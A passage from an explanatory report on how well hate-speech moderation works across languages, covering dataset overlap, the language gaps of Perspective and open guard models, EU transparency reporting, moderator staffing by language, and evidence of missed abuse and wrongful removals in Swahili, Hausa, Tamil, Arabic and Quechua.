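The auditors also found the same Swahili tweets in several datasets. AfriHate's Swahili part contains relabeled tweets from three older collections, and another dataset of 101,014 items combines the same three. A classifier trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other may already have seen many of the test tweets, so the result can't count as out-of-distribution. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili data came from Twitter, so it's unclear how well a classifier would do on Facebook or TikTok.

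Only one auditor rated each portion, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together. The severity ratings are therefore less certain than the agreement and translation figures, which anyone can check in the original papers.

### What current tools and disclosures cover

Perspective will run until the end of the year, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February, so developers who don't already have access can't use it. On the random tweets in *HateDay*, Perspective beat the open-source classifiers in every language except German. Its closure therefore removes a classifier that was weak but often the best public option.

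Open guard models, which check a chatbot's input and output, also leave out many languages. Onuoha and colleagues call PolyGuard's 1.91 million examples the largest multilingual training set for such models. It covers 17 languages, including French but neither Hausa nor Swahili. A tool may also accept languages that nobody has tested it in, as OmniTOX does.

EU law requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight platforms' first reports in a common format, which covered the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor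 country. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it gave figures by country.

The platforms' overall figures cover automated moderation in general, not just hate speech. Facebook reported 100% accuracy after rounding, but only 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content. If YouTube calculated both on the same items, about 1.1% of them broke its rules, and a program that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. The recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way. In any case, the EU's official languages don't include Ukrainian, Arabic or Hausa.

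Platforms must also disclose their moderators' language skills, according to the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, part of a Danish government agency. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had, on average, 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. Millions of people in the EU post in languages for which their platform has no human moderators. The Media Leader reported that X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common.

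Tonneau and colleagues (2026) simulated moderators reviewing the tweets that ranked highest on a combination of hate score and early engagement. With the numbers of moderators that X reported in 2023, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of this engagement would cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. These cost estimates are deliberately high, since they assume that three people review every selected tweet.

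### Missed abuse and wrongful removals

Twitter left most hateful tweets online. Of 706 random tweets that native speakers had labelled as hateful, 144 (20.4%) had disappeared five months later. Twitter removed fewer than that, because some users will have deleted their own tweets. It suspended users who had posted hate at almost the same rate as other users (8.4% and 8.2%).

Only six of 59 hateful tweets from Kenya and four of 51 from Nigeria had disappeared. These numbers are too small to show that enforcement was worse there than elsewhere. They also don't show whether Twitter's classifiers missed the remaining tweets or the company found them and took no action.

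Platforms have both under-moderated and over-moderated posts in languages with little labelled data. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with 22 AI experts, cites repeated failures to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili, the removal of Tamil news articles as dangerous speech, and hidden limits on the reach of Arabic posts about Palestine. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services also over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups.

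Human review doesn't always correct these mistakes, particularly when moderators read a translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people judged Mandarin posts either in the original or in English translation. English-speaking readers and native Mandarin speakers differed in how harmful they judged the posts to be. According to the study, Facebook's reliance on machine translation can lead to wrongful removals.

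Moderators who know a language may still misjudge posts in dialects other than their own. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025, *Content Moderation in the Global South*) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews, group discussions and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. Companies often gave moderators posts in unfamiliar dialects, which led to many errors. Tamil and Quechua speakers were especially worried about wrongful removals, but some Quechua speakers chose Quechua over Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. These findings come from users' and moderators' accounts, so they can't show how common each error is.

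JamiiForums, a Tanzania-based platform in the study, instead assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but Elswah and colleagues question whether the method would work on a much larger platform.
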